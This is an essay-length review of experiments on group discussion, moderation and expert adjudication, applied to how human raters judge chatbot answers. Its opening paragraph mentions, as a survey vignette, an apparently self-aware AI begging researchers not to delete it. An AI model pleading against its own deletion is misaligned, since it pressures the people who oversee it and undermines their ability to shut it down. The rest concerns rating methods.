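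The final private ratings suggest that the high rate of agreement within groups of three did not bring the whole audience closer to a shared view. In three of the four scenarios, the standard deviation of ratings across the audience was higher after the discussion than before. It rose from 3.4 to 3.7 in the scenario about researchers who delete an apparently self-aware AI after it has begged them not to. Some people may have gone back to their own opinions, and different groups may have agreed on different ratings. The AI scenario is the closest this experiment comes to judging chatbots, but it concerns the researchers' conduct, not the quality of an AI's answer.

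### A compromise that did not last

Decisions in the Buenos Aires study had no consequence beyond a number on a sheet of paper, but Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025), in *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, used real money. They gave 216 people, mostly students, ten points worth €0.50 each and asked how many they wanted to keep, with the rest going to a local refugee organisation. Participants first decided alone, then talked in groups of three in an anonymous chat of up to 15 minutes. Jachimowicz and Puppe don't mention a moderator. After the chat, the groups voted on how much each member would keep, and then participants decided alone again.

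The researchers formed some groups from people who had made similar choices in the first round and others from people who had made different choices. Participants were labeled "selfish" if they had kept more than six points and "generous" if they had kept fewer than six.

| Average points kept | Alone, before | Group vote | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded selfish groups | 9.04 | 7.19 | 8.58 |
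| Like-minded generous groups | 2.94 | 3.42 | 2.86 |
| Mixed groups | 6.16 | 5.51 | 6.08 |

The selfish groups became less extreme, the opposite of what happened in Colorado. When members then decided alone, about three quarters of the selfish groups' change disappeared, as did nearly all of the mixed groups' change. The generous groups never changed by more than chance could explain. People selected for extreme choices usually choose less extremely the next time anyway, but that can't explain much of the drop to 7.19, because the same people then went back up to 8.58.

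Conformity is the most likely explanation. The groups chatted for only about five minutes on average, and some barely deliberated because one member proposed a fair-looking split and the others accepted it. In about half the sessions, the median vote decided the outcome, so members did not need to agree, yet 29 of the 37 groups in these sessions voted unanimously. Jachimowicz and Puppe argue that if arguments had persuaded people, their later private choices would have moved in the same direction. *Deliberation and Polarization*, a later account of the experiment, describes discussion as influencing people temporarily without changing their attitudes. Groups that discussed moral dilemmas face to face have shown a similar pattern. They accepted harm for the greater good more readily than their members did alone, either before or after the discussion.

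These results call for caution, partly because the researchers moved the line between selfish and generous from five points to six after seeing the first choices. They also treated members of the same group as separate observations, although the 48 people in the selfish groups took part in only 16 conversations. And someone can sincerely believe that a group should give away half its money while still preferring to keep their own. A person rating a chatbot has no such financial reason to abandon the group's verdict. But three strangers rating a chatbot can just as easily settle on an inoffensive number in the middle of a scale.

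### Talking compared with thinking alone

None of these experiments gave participants a serious chance to think the question through alone instead. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, made that comparison in 2017 with constituents of two US senators, Mike Crapo and Thom Tillis. The subject was immigration reform, and participants knew that the senators would receive a report on their views. The experiment had three conditions:

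- **Discussion:** 198 people took part in 39 online text discussions, which lasted 45 minutes to an hour. They considered three approaches to reform, with the arguments for and against each.
- **Individual reflection:** 102 people worked through the same videos, questions and trade-offs in a survey that made it hard to skip ahead.
- **Control:** 102 people had access to the same information but could skip it.

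These discussions had moderators who followed a loose script, so the experiment compares moderated discussion with individual reflection. It cannot show what the same people would have gained from talking without a moderator.

Minozzi and colleagues averaged the answers to 41 survey questions about what participants got out of the experience. Discussion raised the average by 5.8 percentage points compared with the control group, and individual reflection raised it by 3.3.

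| Increase over the control group, in percentage points | Discussion | Individual reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the session | 10 | 4 |
| Feeling that one's mind had changed | 9 | 5 |
| Enthusiasm about the issue | 9 | 3 |
| Correct answers to factual questions | 4 | 7 |

Discussion did best on how people felt about the experience and themselves. It had no advantage in factual knowledge; reflection had a small lead there, but that could easily be due to chance. The groups also took several times as long as the survey, which most participants could finish in 10 to 20 minutes, and people had to attend at a fixed time. The researchers reweighted the data to correct for differences in who took part, but reweighting cannot correct for differences they did not measure.

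Nobody measured agreement, which is the bigger limitation for judging chatbots. A person can feel that a discussion changed their mind without ending up any closer to the other members' views. Thinking alone produced more than half of the overall benefit, which supports including a condition where people think alone. The results also suggest that if raters mostly need to learn facts, such as how scholarship rules work, a well-designed survey may do as well as a meeting.

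### How the discussion opens

How a discussion opens can influence how much people affect each other. In *Small Differences that Matter*, Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014) had 122 students in Geneva discuss, in 12 groups of nine to eleven, whether long-term foreign residents should have political rights. The discussions lasted about 75 minutes, and the researchers randomly assigned the students to one of three openings. In the first, members stated and justified a position. In the second, they introduced themselves without taking a position. In the third, they discussed relevant values, principles and facts, and took a position only after about 40 minutes.

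Every group had a moderator, but the researchers kept the role as small as they could. The moderators were young men trained to manage requests to speak, and they gave no information about the subject. The groups therefore had some leadership but no content expert. The reflection in the third opening took place aloud in the group, so the experiment had no condition in which people reflected alone.

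| | Position first | No position | Reflection first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of opinion change, on a scale of 0 to 10 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Clear gain in factual knowledge | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opinion change for each extra point in the other members' median starting view | 0.17 | 1.14 | 0.49 |
| Recommendation forms submitted | 12 | 10 | 17 |

Students who began without stating a position changed their opinions most, moving strongly toward the views the rest of their group held beforehand, but showed no measurable learning. Their support for political rights for foreigners fell by 1.4 points on average, even though almost nobody in any group argued explicitly against those rights. Students who stated a position first made more relevant points and fewer empty remarks. Baccaro and colleagues conclude that opinion change may be a poor sign of good deliberation, since here it came with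 weaker discussion and apparent pressure to conform.

The last row of the table matters most for agreement. Members could submit a recommendation as a whole group, in smaller factions or individually, so fewer recommendation forms mean more agreement. The groups that opened without positions submitted the fewest forms and so came closest to consensus, although there was also the least reason to trust their consensus.

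This result is only suggestive because there were just four groups for each opening. The difference between 10 forms and 12 is tiny, and the estimate of group influence for the reflection-first groups is too imprecise to show that it was lower than in the groups without positions. Even so, asking raters to privately write down a score and a reason before anyone speaks is easy enough to justify on this evidence. A private note should protect them from the group's influence without the embarrassment of retreating from a public statement. That embarrassment may be why the students who stated their opinions at the start changed them least.

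Baccaro and colleagues had expected the reflection-first opening to work best, and they suspected that a moderator's request was not enough to make people reflect. A more recent experiment, reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), fits that suspicion. In it, 1,173 Americans discussed a policy by text chat in groups of three, and the paper mentions no moderator. Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes either watching an irrelevant video, answering written questions about their own reasoning, or talking to a chatbot that asked such questions without taking sides.

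The groups that had talked to the chatbot later had better discussions, scoring about 0.3 standard deviations higher than groups in either of the other conditions. The written questions alone seem to have added little. Participants who used the chatbot also tended to change their opinions during the solitary stage, while the others changed theirs after the discussion. Well-prompted reflection can apparently produce some of the opinion change that people credit to conversation. But a language model scored the discussions, using a standard index that rewards justification and respect, and a higher score on that index does not necessarily mean a better or more stable verdict.

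### When agreement forms, and when it lasts

People don't always agree, even with briefings, expert panels and an automated moderator. At the 2023 event run with Meta, Goyal and colleagues found that the spread of opinion fell by more than 10% on 45% of the questions, compared with 14% of them in the control group. Without that support, a group seems most likely to agree if its members start close together, if someone confident holds a middle position, or if there is an obvious norm to settle on, such as an even split, but it can still be wrong in any of these cases.

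Much less is known about whether the agreement lasts. Participants in all of these experiments gave their final private answers at the end of the session, so the results show only whether agreement lasted for minutes. Over that time, the Colorado groups kept their agreement, while the refugee-donation groups lost most of theirs. The direction of the pressure may explain the difference. Discussion in the Colorado groups pushed people further the way they already leaned and gave them new reasons to lean that way. The selfish donors were instead pulled away from what they wanted, with few reasons to change beyond appearing fair. If this explanation is right, private agreement is easiest to obtain in like-minded groups, whose verdicts other people are least likely to share.

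The same reasoning suggests that when an independent group judges a chatbot, factual corrections will outlast compromises on taste. Members who learn that a scholarship rule doesn't exist will still know it when they judge alone a week later. If the group settles on a 5 for tone because one person said 3 and another said 7, neither has learned anything that would keep them from returning to their original score.

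## What happens when raters discuss labels, and when experts settle them?

Data labelling is a good place to test whether discussion settles matters of fact better than matters of taste, because some labelling tasks have right answers and others don't. In the usual workflow, several raters label each item independently, and a program flags the items they disagree on. The raters then discuss each flagged item, or an adjudicator reviews it. Finally, the project team records one label and sometimes discards the others.

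A majority vote is the easiest way to settle a conflict, so discussion and adjudication are worth the extra effort only if they do better than a vote. The workflow also reviews only conflicts, so discussion can't catch a mistake that every rater makes, such as believing in a scholarship rule that doesn't exist.

In some of the studies below, lay raters discuss items with each other or with a language model. In others, experts judge items and settle conflicts in their own labels or other people's. No study has an expert moderate a lay group, so the studies are evidence about independent deliberation and adjudication, but not about expert-moderated deliberation.

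### Arguing in pairs

A vote fails when most raters make the same mistake. MicroTalk, a system from 2016, tried to solve this by showing raters one written argument for the opposite answer and letting them reconsider. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the written argument with a live chat between two crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) who had given different answers. Workers first had to learn the labelling rules, practise recognising a good argument and pass a test. They answered every question alone before the system paired them up. Nobody moderated the chats, and either person could leave once the discussion stopped being useful.

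In one task, workers decided whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a certain place. The rules are harder than they sound. For example, a national official counts as living in the country, but a city official doesn't count as living in the city. On 23 difficult questions, live chats raised workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while a single written argument raised it by 6.8 points. In the other task, a word puzzle with up to ten possible answers, chats raised the accuracy of 12 workers from 66.7% to 98.8%.

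These are large gains, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers designed the puzzles to have one best answer and paid a bonus to workers who held that answer at the end of a chat. Chen and colleagues coded the transcripts and attributed 79% of the changed answers in the first task to a convincing argument and 18% to a better understanding of the rules. Discussion can show a rater that they have misread a rule, but there is no rule to consult when two raters disagree about whether a chatbot was too brisk.

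The chats also took far more worker time, about 225 seconds each, compared with 14 seconds for reading a written argument and reconsidering. Afterward, workers answered a few new questions alone. In the first task, those who had chatted got 73.9% right, those who had read arguments got 69.3%, and those who had done neither got 66.7%, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Because the questions were new, they tested learning and don't show whether workers would have stood by the answers they had agreed on.

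### Disagreements that discussion cannot end

A disagreement is *resolvable* if discussion can end it on its merits, for example because one rater missed a word or misapplied a rule. It is *irresolvable* if it remains after the raters understand each other, because the item leaves out something they need to know, the instructions don't cover the case, or their values differ. Mike Schaekermann and colleagues studied this distinction in 2018 by letting crowd workers discuss text classification tasks, some more subjective than others. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) cites the experiment as evidence that resolving a disagreement is not always possible or desirable, even when raters can deliberate.

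Researchers can't directly observe whether a disagreement can be resolved, only whether it had ended by the time the discussion stopped. Some disagreements that remain after a short discussion would have ended in a longer one, and other disagreements end because one person gives way.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tried to identify in advance which items were worth discussing. They asked each rater for a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. A wide range means that the rater finds the item ambiguous. Narrow ranges in different places mean that the raters are sure of their answers but disagree. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two measures are:

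ambiguity for one rater = top of the range − bottom of the range

A's agreement with B = (length of the overlap / length of A's range) − length of B's range

The second formula subtracts the length of B's range because a longer range would overlap more with A's by chance. Suppose A would accept any score from 0.2 to 0.4 for the scholarship answer, and B any score from 0.3 to 0.7. A's agreement with B is 0.1/0.2 − 0.4, or 0.1, and B's agreement with A is 0.1/0.4 − 0.2, or 0.05. Both are slightly better than chance. If B's range were 0.6 to 1, the figures would fall to −0.4 and −0.2. An item's ambiguity score is the average length of its ranges. To get its disagreement score, the researchers add up each rater's agreement with the others, average the totals and reverse the sign.

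### Turning a discussion into a rule

Chen and Zhang used these measures on two tasks, rating the similarity of 50 word pairs and the toxicity of 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Groups of two or three workers discussed items they disagreed on and wrote a guideline to help other raters with similar items. They did not have to agree on a score. The researchers removed duplicate guidelines, tidied the wording and added the guidelines to the instructions. New raters then scored all the items alone.

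The new raters disagreed less on the most disputed tenth of the items, where the disagreement score fell by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Across all items, the guidelines had no significant effect, and average disagreement rose slightly.

The gains on the most disputed items are less certain than they look. These were only five of the 50 items in each task, and the researchers picked them because raters had disagreed about them most the first time, so disagreement would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Raters who received extra context instead of guidelines showed no significant fall in disagreement on the same items, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the difference between guidelines and context wasn't significant either, so some of the improvement may come from how the researchers chose the items.

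The benefit may not have spread because the guidelines were too narrow or too vague. Under one, statements about policies, as opposed to people, are not toxic, which covers only a few comments. Under another, demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic, which leaves raters to argue about what is condescending. A group that wrote "chatbots should not be dismissive" after discussing the scholarship answer would have the same problem with "dismissive". The guidelines also made raters less sure of their own scores on the most disputed word pairs, perhaps because raters noticed considerations they had overlooked.

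The design is still useful for judging chatbots, because it separates the discussion from the final ratings. If new raters agree after reading a guideline, they can't be giving in to a confident member of a group they never met. The guideline can still be bad, but others can read it and object.

Live discussion is hard to organise on a large scale because two people have to be free at the same time. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) replaced the human partner with a language model that asks Socratic questions, so that raters can deliberate whenever they like. They also wanted to preserve diverse perspectives that a single label would hide. This method is closer to individual reflection than to group discussion. It removes the pressure to agree with another worker, but raters also lose the chance to learn what another worker noticed. Because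 every rater has the same partner, any slant in the model's questions could push all their labels in the same direction, and the result could look like independent agreement.

### Experts and sleep recordings

Experts also disagree, even with detailed rules. To diagnose sleep disorders, technologists divide a night's recording into 30-second windows and assign each window to one of five stages, such as REM sleep. Schaekermann and colleagues studied 36 experts doing this in panels of three, with each panel scoring the recording of one of twelve patients. The panel members first scored the recording individually, then had a chance to settle their differences.

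The researchers first tried live discussion. When three technologists met in person, the most dominant and those who seemed most expert swayed the others, and something similar happened in a moderated video call. In the main study, the experts therefore took turns responding in writing, under pseudonyms. An expert reviewing a disputed window could see the panel's current labels and earlier explanations, and had to cite at least one scoring rule to support their own label.

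The panels disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 windows, or 44%. They resolved 2,876 of these disagreements, which raised unanimity from 56% of all windows to 84%, and left the other 1,667 (37%) unresolved. Adjudication also lowered, on average, the share of the night scored as REM sleep. Doctors use that share in diagnosis and treatment, so the choice of procedure could affect a patient's care.

Conflicts were more likely to stay unresolved when panel members differed in experience, came from different places or had viewed the data through different frequency filters. Windows in which the signal changed partway through were also harder to settle. The strongest predictors of an unresolved conflict were disagreements about whether a particular feature was present, above all the slow brain waves that mark deep sleep.

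This last finding is partly a result of the method. Experts had to cite rules that supported their labels, and different labels usually rest on different features, so two experts who still disagreed about the stage would tend to cite different features whatever had caused the dispute. The finding is more useful for improving the scoring rules. If experts often split over slow waves, the rule writers know which definition to improve. Developers could learn something similar by asking raters to cite a criterion whenever they mark down a chatbot's answer.

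Some of the 37% of disputes left unresolved might have been settled with more discussion, because each expert had only one turn to reconsider and the first to go never got to answer the other two. The 63% that were resolved may also include some where experts changed their labels for poor reasons. In an early test of the system, some experts did so without reading the discussion at all, which is why the final version opened it automatically. The study also had no group that reviewed its labels without seeing anyone else's, and no second panel scored the same recording. It therefore shows that agreement rose within panels, but not that another panel would have reached the same labels.

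### Would another panel agree?

*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) did use a second panel. Six radiologists each examined 1,100 chest X-rays for six kinds of abnormality, first alone and then in two separate panels of three that discussed their disagreements anonymously in writing. Each panel had two rounds to reach a consensus, and a majority vote settled any remaining disagreements.

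The panels resolved 88% of their disagreements within the two rounds. The table shows the agreement between the two sides, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The "any reader" column counts an abnormality as present if at least one of the three radiologists saw it before the discussion.

| Finding | One reader per side | Majority vote | Any reader | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
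| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Averaged over the six findings, alpha is 0.37 for single readers, 0.52 for majority votes and 0.55 after discussion. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining three opinions, which requires no discussion. The discussions would seem far more successful if judged by the 88% alone.

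Some differences behind the average matter for chatbot ratings. Radiologists disagreed about fractures mostly because some had missed one. If any member of a panel had seen a fracture, the others usually agreed once they knew about it. But the "any reader" rule did just as well without discussion. When raters disagree only because some missed a detail, a form that lets each rater flag an error may be enough.

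Judging fluid in the lungs was more subjective, because radiologists had to decide how much fluid was enough to count. Discussion helped most here, because both panels became stricter and settled most disputes as "absent", which brought them closer together. For nodules, the second panel was more inclined to give a hedged answer, which the researchers counted as "present", and agreement between the panels fell. Discussion can give each panel a consistent standard, but two panels agree more only if they happen to adopt similar standards. Two groups discussing how cautious a chatbot should be could easily settle on different standards, even if the members of each group largely agreed with one another.

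### Adjudicating medical chatbot answers

The most direct evidence on AI outputs comes from *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), which collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. Medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers checked the answers section by section for factual errors. All raters agreed on 77% of the 1,741 sections that contained claims and had at least two raters. When they all agreed, it was almost always that a section had no errors, and they unanimously marked only six sections as errors.

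Many of these agreements were probably mistaken. Cecil and Freedman also had a language model, GPT-5, look for errors. They sent 834 sections to adjudicators, nearly all because the raters had disagreed with each other or with the model. Some adjudicators were medical experts. Others were fact checkers certified by a recruitment platform, who had to find published evidence. Both groups judged that most of these sections contained errors. Measured against the resulting labels, a typical first-round rater had caught only about a fifth of the errors. A workflow that reviewed only conflicts between human raters would have missed the 389 sections that the model alone had flagged.

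The raters' overall impressions were also poor guides. Most of the longer answers they had given the highest possible overall score contained at least one section later labelled an error. A group that discusses whether an answer is good as a whole could therefore reach a sincere and stable agreement without noticing its errors. Going through the answer in sections should help, although these raters did that too and still missed most of the errors.

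The adjudicators did not agree reliably either. Two medical experts separately reviewed 114 of the sections:

| Verdict of the two experts | Sections |
|---|---|
| Both found an error | 90 |
| Both found no error | 2 |
| They disagreed | 22 |

The two experts agreed 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05 because they called nearly everything an error. They both cleared only two of the 24 sections that at least one of them cleared. Pairs of fact checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections, and the counts imply an alpha of about 0.15. These figures come from sections that someone had already disputed, so adjudicators would probably agree more often on a random sample.

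Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as an error. Adjudicators sometimes objected to missing information or faulty citations, which the first-round instructions had not asked raters to check, so some of the errors the first raters "missed" were outside their task.

The adjudicators worked alone, but their judgements weren't fully independent. They first judged a section themselves, then read comments from the earlier raters and the model. After reading the comments, some medical experts changed their judgement of a section from correct to error. The comments may have drawn their attention to a real mistake, but Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a compelling but wrong comment could have had the same effect.

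The choice of final labels greatly changed how good the language model looked. Only 2% of the errors it flagged counted as real when judged by the sections on which the first raters all agreed, compared with 90% when judged by the adjudicated labels. The 90% figure is more believable, but it is somewhat too high because the adjudicators had read the model's comments.

### Scoring the same diagnoses twice

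Having experts meet to agree on a verdict doesn't remove the problem. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, used panels of two specialists to evaluate AI diagnoses of hospital patients in South Africa. The specialists studied each case independently, met to agree on their own diagnosis, and then scored the AI's diagnosis against it from 1 to 5. A second set of panels re-scored 30 of the diagnoses.

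The two sets of panels gave exactly the same score only 30% to 37% of the time, depending on what they were scoring. Weighted kappa was 0.41 for the main diagnosis, 0.32 for patient safety, 0.31 for clinical reasoning and 0.15 for the list of other conditions that might explain the symptoms. With only 30 diagnoses, these estimates are very uncertain, and the 95% intervals include zero for all but the main diagnosis.

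The second panels also saw only the AI's diagnosis and the first panel's conclusions and reasoning, not the full case. In one case, the first panel's safety score depended on the patient's age, because doctors treat strokes differently in younger and older people. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect missing information, and the study can't show how much. The disagreement is still a reason not to treat one panel's score as the right answer, but it isn't a good estimate of how often fully informed panels would disagree.

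Consensus doesn't prevent simple mistakes either. In one case, the first panel gave an AI diagnosis a low safety score for leaving out tuberculosis, although the AI had included it.

### Separate votes or a joint verdict?

Discussion lets one person's evidence reach everyone, but it also lets one person's mistake do so. Suppose three raters each have a 70% chance of labelling an item correctly, and their errors are independent. The group's accuracy then depends on how it reaches a verdict:

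| How the group decides | Chance of a correct label |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, without discussion | 78% |
| Everyone follows the first speaker | 70% |
| One correct member always convinces the others | 97% |
| One mistaken member always convinces the others | 34% |

The third row resembles the word puzzles, where a worker could show a partner why an answer failed. It also fits a case where one rater can look up a scholarship rule. Nobody can demonstrate the right answer in a dispute about tone, so the group has less protection against the outcomes in the second and fourth rows. A vote is safer there, though the 78% figure applies only if there is a correct label to find.

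Medical research gives some support to both expert discussion and pooling independent opinions. Schaekermann and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which expert discussion caught more cases than a majority vote did, and another in which pooling doctors' independent opinions beat individual diagnosis across a range of tasks. The second study did not test whether discussion would have done better than pooling.

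A joint label also removes information about how reliable the label is. Cecil and Freedman could detect disagreement among medical experts only because pairs of experts had reviewed the same sections separately. If each pair had met and agreed on a label, the dataset would have shown perfect agreement on all 114 sections. A single adjudicator hides even more, because a personal preference, such as one for explicit warnings, could affect thousands of labels without producing any visible disagreement.

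Developers can combine the two. Raters can first work alone, recording a score and a reason, then exchange arguments anonymously, while the project keeps both the original and the revised labels. A second group can repeat some of the work without seeing the first group's verdicts. It should also receive some items on which the first raters all agreed, since the medical chatbot study suggests that many errors occur in such items.

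For factual disputes, the project can then record the answer that the evidence supports. When raters disagree about tone or caution, it may do better to keep their differing labels, or to write its own rule and test whether new raters can apply it. Although sleep scoring has a detailed rulebook, one of the sleep technologists similarly argued that scorers should recognise "truly subjective cases" instead of forcing a consensus on them.

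## Does a moderator help a group agree?

A moderator can stop a like-minded group from becoming more extreme, at least during the session. There is much less evidence that moderated groups agree more than unmoderated ones. In the closest tests, researchers randomly assigned people to moderated or unmoderated discussions, in Finland about the status of the Swedish language and in Slovenia about school discipline. The clearest results concern how extreme opinions became and how participants rated the discussion, rather than whether they agreed. None of the experiments below involved AI outputs.

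### What a moderator does

Each of a moderator's usual steps should remove an obstacle to sound agreement:

| Step | Obstacle it should remove | Example from the scholarship dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Sets rules | Members don't know what a good discussion requires | Everyone must give a reason with their score |
| Shares out speaking time | Confident members dominate, and someone with useful knowledge keeps quiet | Invites a quiet member who has applied for scholarships to speak |
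| Asks for reasons | Members copy a score without knowing what supports it | Asks why the answer deserves a 3 and not a 5 |
| Brings in missing views | Like-minded members hear only one side | Asks what a user who wanted a blunt answer would think |
| Summarises | Members use the same word for different complaints | Checks whether "dismissive" refers to the tone or to the lack of help |

Moderators carry out these steps very differently. Some intervene only when a discussion stalls or someone breaks a rule, while others lead the group through a detailed plan. *Matching Facilitation Methods to Deliberative Purposes* points out that there are no standards for appropriate moderation, such as whether it is enough to give everyone a chance to speak or whether the moderator should also make sure that the others have understood. Two experiments on "moderation" may therefore be testing different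 things.

### Like-minded groups in Finland

Finnish-speaking pupils in Finland have to study Swedish, the country's other national language, and many Finnish speakers want to make it voluntary. Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Samtal om svenskan*, used this dispute to test whether moderation prevents group polarisation. They surveyed Finnish speakers on 14 statements about Swedish and added up each person's answers into a score from 0 (most hostile) to 14 (most favourable). They put people who scored 6 or less in one camp and people who scored above 8 in the other, and left out everyone in between.

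In November 2014, members of each camp met in small groups with others from the same camp, some face to face and some by video. Everyone received the same neutral facts, and the discussions lasted two hours. Within each camp, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of two conditions. In the first, a moderator introduced and enforced five rules:

- Everyone should be able to take part equally.
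- There are no right or wrong opinions, and nobody has the final truth.
- Members should always try to justify their opinions.
- Members should respect each other and be open to other opinions, including those held outside the group.
- Members should try to see things from other people's point of view.

The second condition had no rules, and the moderator followed the discussion without steering it. Because the free groups were also observed, being watched can't explain the difference between the conditions. Participants answered the 14 questions again after the discussion.

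| | Moderator and rules | Free discussion |
|---|---|---|
| **Camp against Swedish:** people | 46 | 42 |
| Average score before | 4.15 | 4.15 |
| Change | +0.32 | −0.25 |
| **Camp for Swedish:** people | 52 | 47 |
| Average score before | 10.24 | 10.18 |
| Change | −0.03 | +0.37 |
| **Both camps:** shift towards their own extreme | −0.16 | +0.31 |

Free discussion made both camps more extreme, while moderated discussion made the opponents of Swedish slightly milder and left its supporters' views unchanged. The gap between the camps grew by 0.62 points after free discussion and shrank by 0.35 points after moderated discussion. The difference was especially clear on Swedish in schools, the most topical part of the dispute. After moderated discussion, supporters of Swedish became more willing to make studying it voluntary, by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. After free discussion, they became slightly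 less willing.

These effects are small on a 14-point scale, and the statistical tests were lenient. Lindell and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which test for a difference only in the expected direction, and counted any p-value below 0.10 as significant. The combined result for both camps (p = 0.01) would pass a stricter test, but the differences within each camp (p = 0.04 and 0.05) would not. The opponents' shift after free discussion could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). The tests also treated people who had talked to each other as independent observations, which makes all these results look more certain than they are.

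Two other papers report the same pattern. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) covers the face-to-face and online discussions and finds polarisation only where there were no rules. Strandberg and Grönlund, in *The virtues of online deliberation*, analysed the online discussions, which had 110 participants, and found that only the unmoderated groups polarised. Moderation had few effects on knowledge, and not all of them were positive. All three papers draw on the same 2014 experiment, so they don't confirm the result independently, but they do suggest that it wasn't limited to face-to-face discussion.

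### Less extreme does not mean more agreed

The Finnish results show how each camp's average changed, but not whether the members of a group ended up closer together. The Colorado groups became more uniform as they polarised, so preventing polarisation could leave members further apart. Suppose four cautious raters score a chatbot answer 6, 7, 7 and 8. If a moderator asks for the case against caution and the scores become 5, 6, 7 and 8, the group hasn't polarised, but its members agree less than before.

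A moderator could still help different groups reach the same verdict, which is another part of stable agreement. If free discussion drives differently composed groups apart, moderation should make the verdict depend less on who is in the group. In Finland, moderation kept the disagreement between the two camps from growing but did not come close to ending it, and they still finished 5.7 points apart on average.

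It's also unclear whether moderated discussion made people any less extreme than no discussion would have. Lindell and colleagues selected participants for their strong answers to the first survey, and such people tend to answer more moderately the second time anyway. The same shift appeared in an earlier Finnish experiment, on immigration, which also used a 14-point scale and sorted people into camps for and against, but included a control group of 369 people who only answered the surveys. The control group's opponents of immigration became 0.49 points more accepting, and its supporters became 0.51 points less accepting.

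The other 207 participants spent about four hours in either like-minded or mixed groups, all with a trained moderator, written rules and a factual briefing. Opponents of immigration in like-minded groups became 0.67 points more accepting, but this was only 0.18 points more than the change in the control group, which had no discussion. The shift is therefore weaker evidence against polarisation than its size suggests. Supporters in like-minded groups became slightly more extreme, while those in the control group became milder, so even moderated discussion seems to have pushed supporters towards their extreme.

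Mixing the groups had a larger effect. Opponents who talked to supporters became about 1.8 points more accepting, but the supporters in those groups hardly changed. This experiment suggests that developers would do better to recruit a more varied group than to add a moderator to a like-minded one.

Participants in the immigration experiment answered the questions again three weeks later, and the changes had not faded. Opponents from the like-minded groups had become even more accepting, for a total change of 1.1 points. Because the changes lasted, conformity to the group is a less likely explanation for them. But the control group was not surveyed at three weeks, so some of the later change may not have come from the discussion.

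### A professional moderator in Slovenia

In *The Impact of Facilitation on the Quality of Deliberation and Attitude Change*, Kuhar, Krmelj and Petrič (2019) note that many researchers consider a moderator essential to good deliberation, but few have tested this with random assignment. Their experiment involved 226 teachers at 13 Slovenian primary schools. Each school held two simultaneous 90-minute discussions on discipline, with teachers randomly divided between them. A professional moderator led one, using a structured plan that covered equal participation, giving reasons, respect, honesty and willingness to change one's mind. In the other, a researcher asked questions only to keep the group on topic.

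Kuhar and Jeznik report in *Effects of Group Discussion Attachment Styles and Facilitation* that the teachers rated the group's discussion higher with the moderator. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 4.07 with the moderator and 3.85 without, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They rated their own contributions 4.24 with the moderator and 4.16 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

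The moderator helped some teachers more than others. Teachers who felt anxious in group discussions, for instance because they found it hard to state an opinion firmly, thought they had contributed better with a moderator. Teachers who disliked opening up to a group thought less of the moderated discussions than their colleagues did. Kuhar and Jeznik suggest that these teachers would have preferred not to take part in the way the moderator required. Helping anxious members contribute matters when a group rates chatbots, because one of them may be the person who noticed that an answer was missing a source.

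A pleasant and orderly discussion can still end in disagreement, or in agreement on a mistake. The teachers may also have judged the moderated sessions more favorably because they looked professional. One person led all the moderated groups, so the difference may be specific to that person. The teachers were colleagues who already knew how to talk to each other, so a moderator might make more difference among strangers.

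### Many opinions change, but few converge

The largest study of moderated groups, *Deliberative Distortions?* by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, measured whether members converged in 21 Deliberative Polls. At these events, a random sample of the public reads balanced briefings, discusses the issues in lightly moderated small groups, and questions panels of experts. Participants record their opinions privately before and after. The data cover 5,736 people in 372 groups, mostly in the United States and Britain, and 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue.

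With every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers calculated:

convergence = standard deviation before − standard deviation after

polarisation = (average after − average before) × side

Here side is 1 if the group started above the midpoint and −1 if it started below, so polarisation is positive when the group moves towards the nearer extreme. For example, a group that goes from 0.3 to 0.2 has a polarisation of (0.2 − 0.3) × −1, or 0.1. A third measure, domination, is positive when the group's average moves towards the opinions its socially advantaged members held at the start. The researchers calculated it separately for men, better-educated people and richer people, and for people with all three advantages.

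| | Average | Share of cases above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarisation | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination | −0.015 to 0.008 | 44.7% to 48.5% |

Members' opinions converged somewhat more often than they spread out, but the average convergence was only 0.013, less than the effect of two people in a group of 20 each moving 0.1 closer to the group's average. Each person's opinion changed by an average of 0.203. Some of that change must be noise, and the analysis has no control group to show how much. Still, people who took part in these moderated discussions seem to have reconsidered their opinions without coming to agree.

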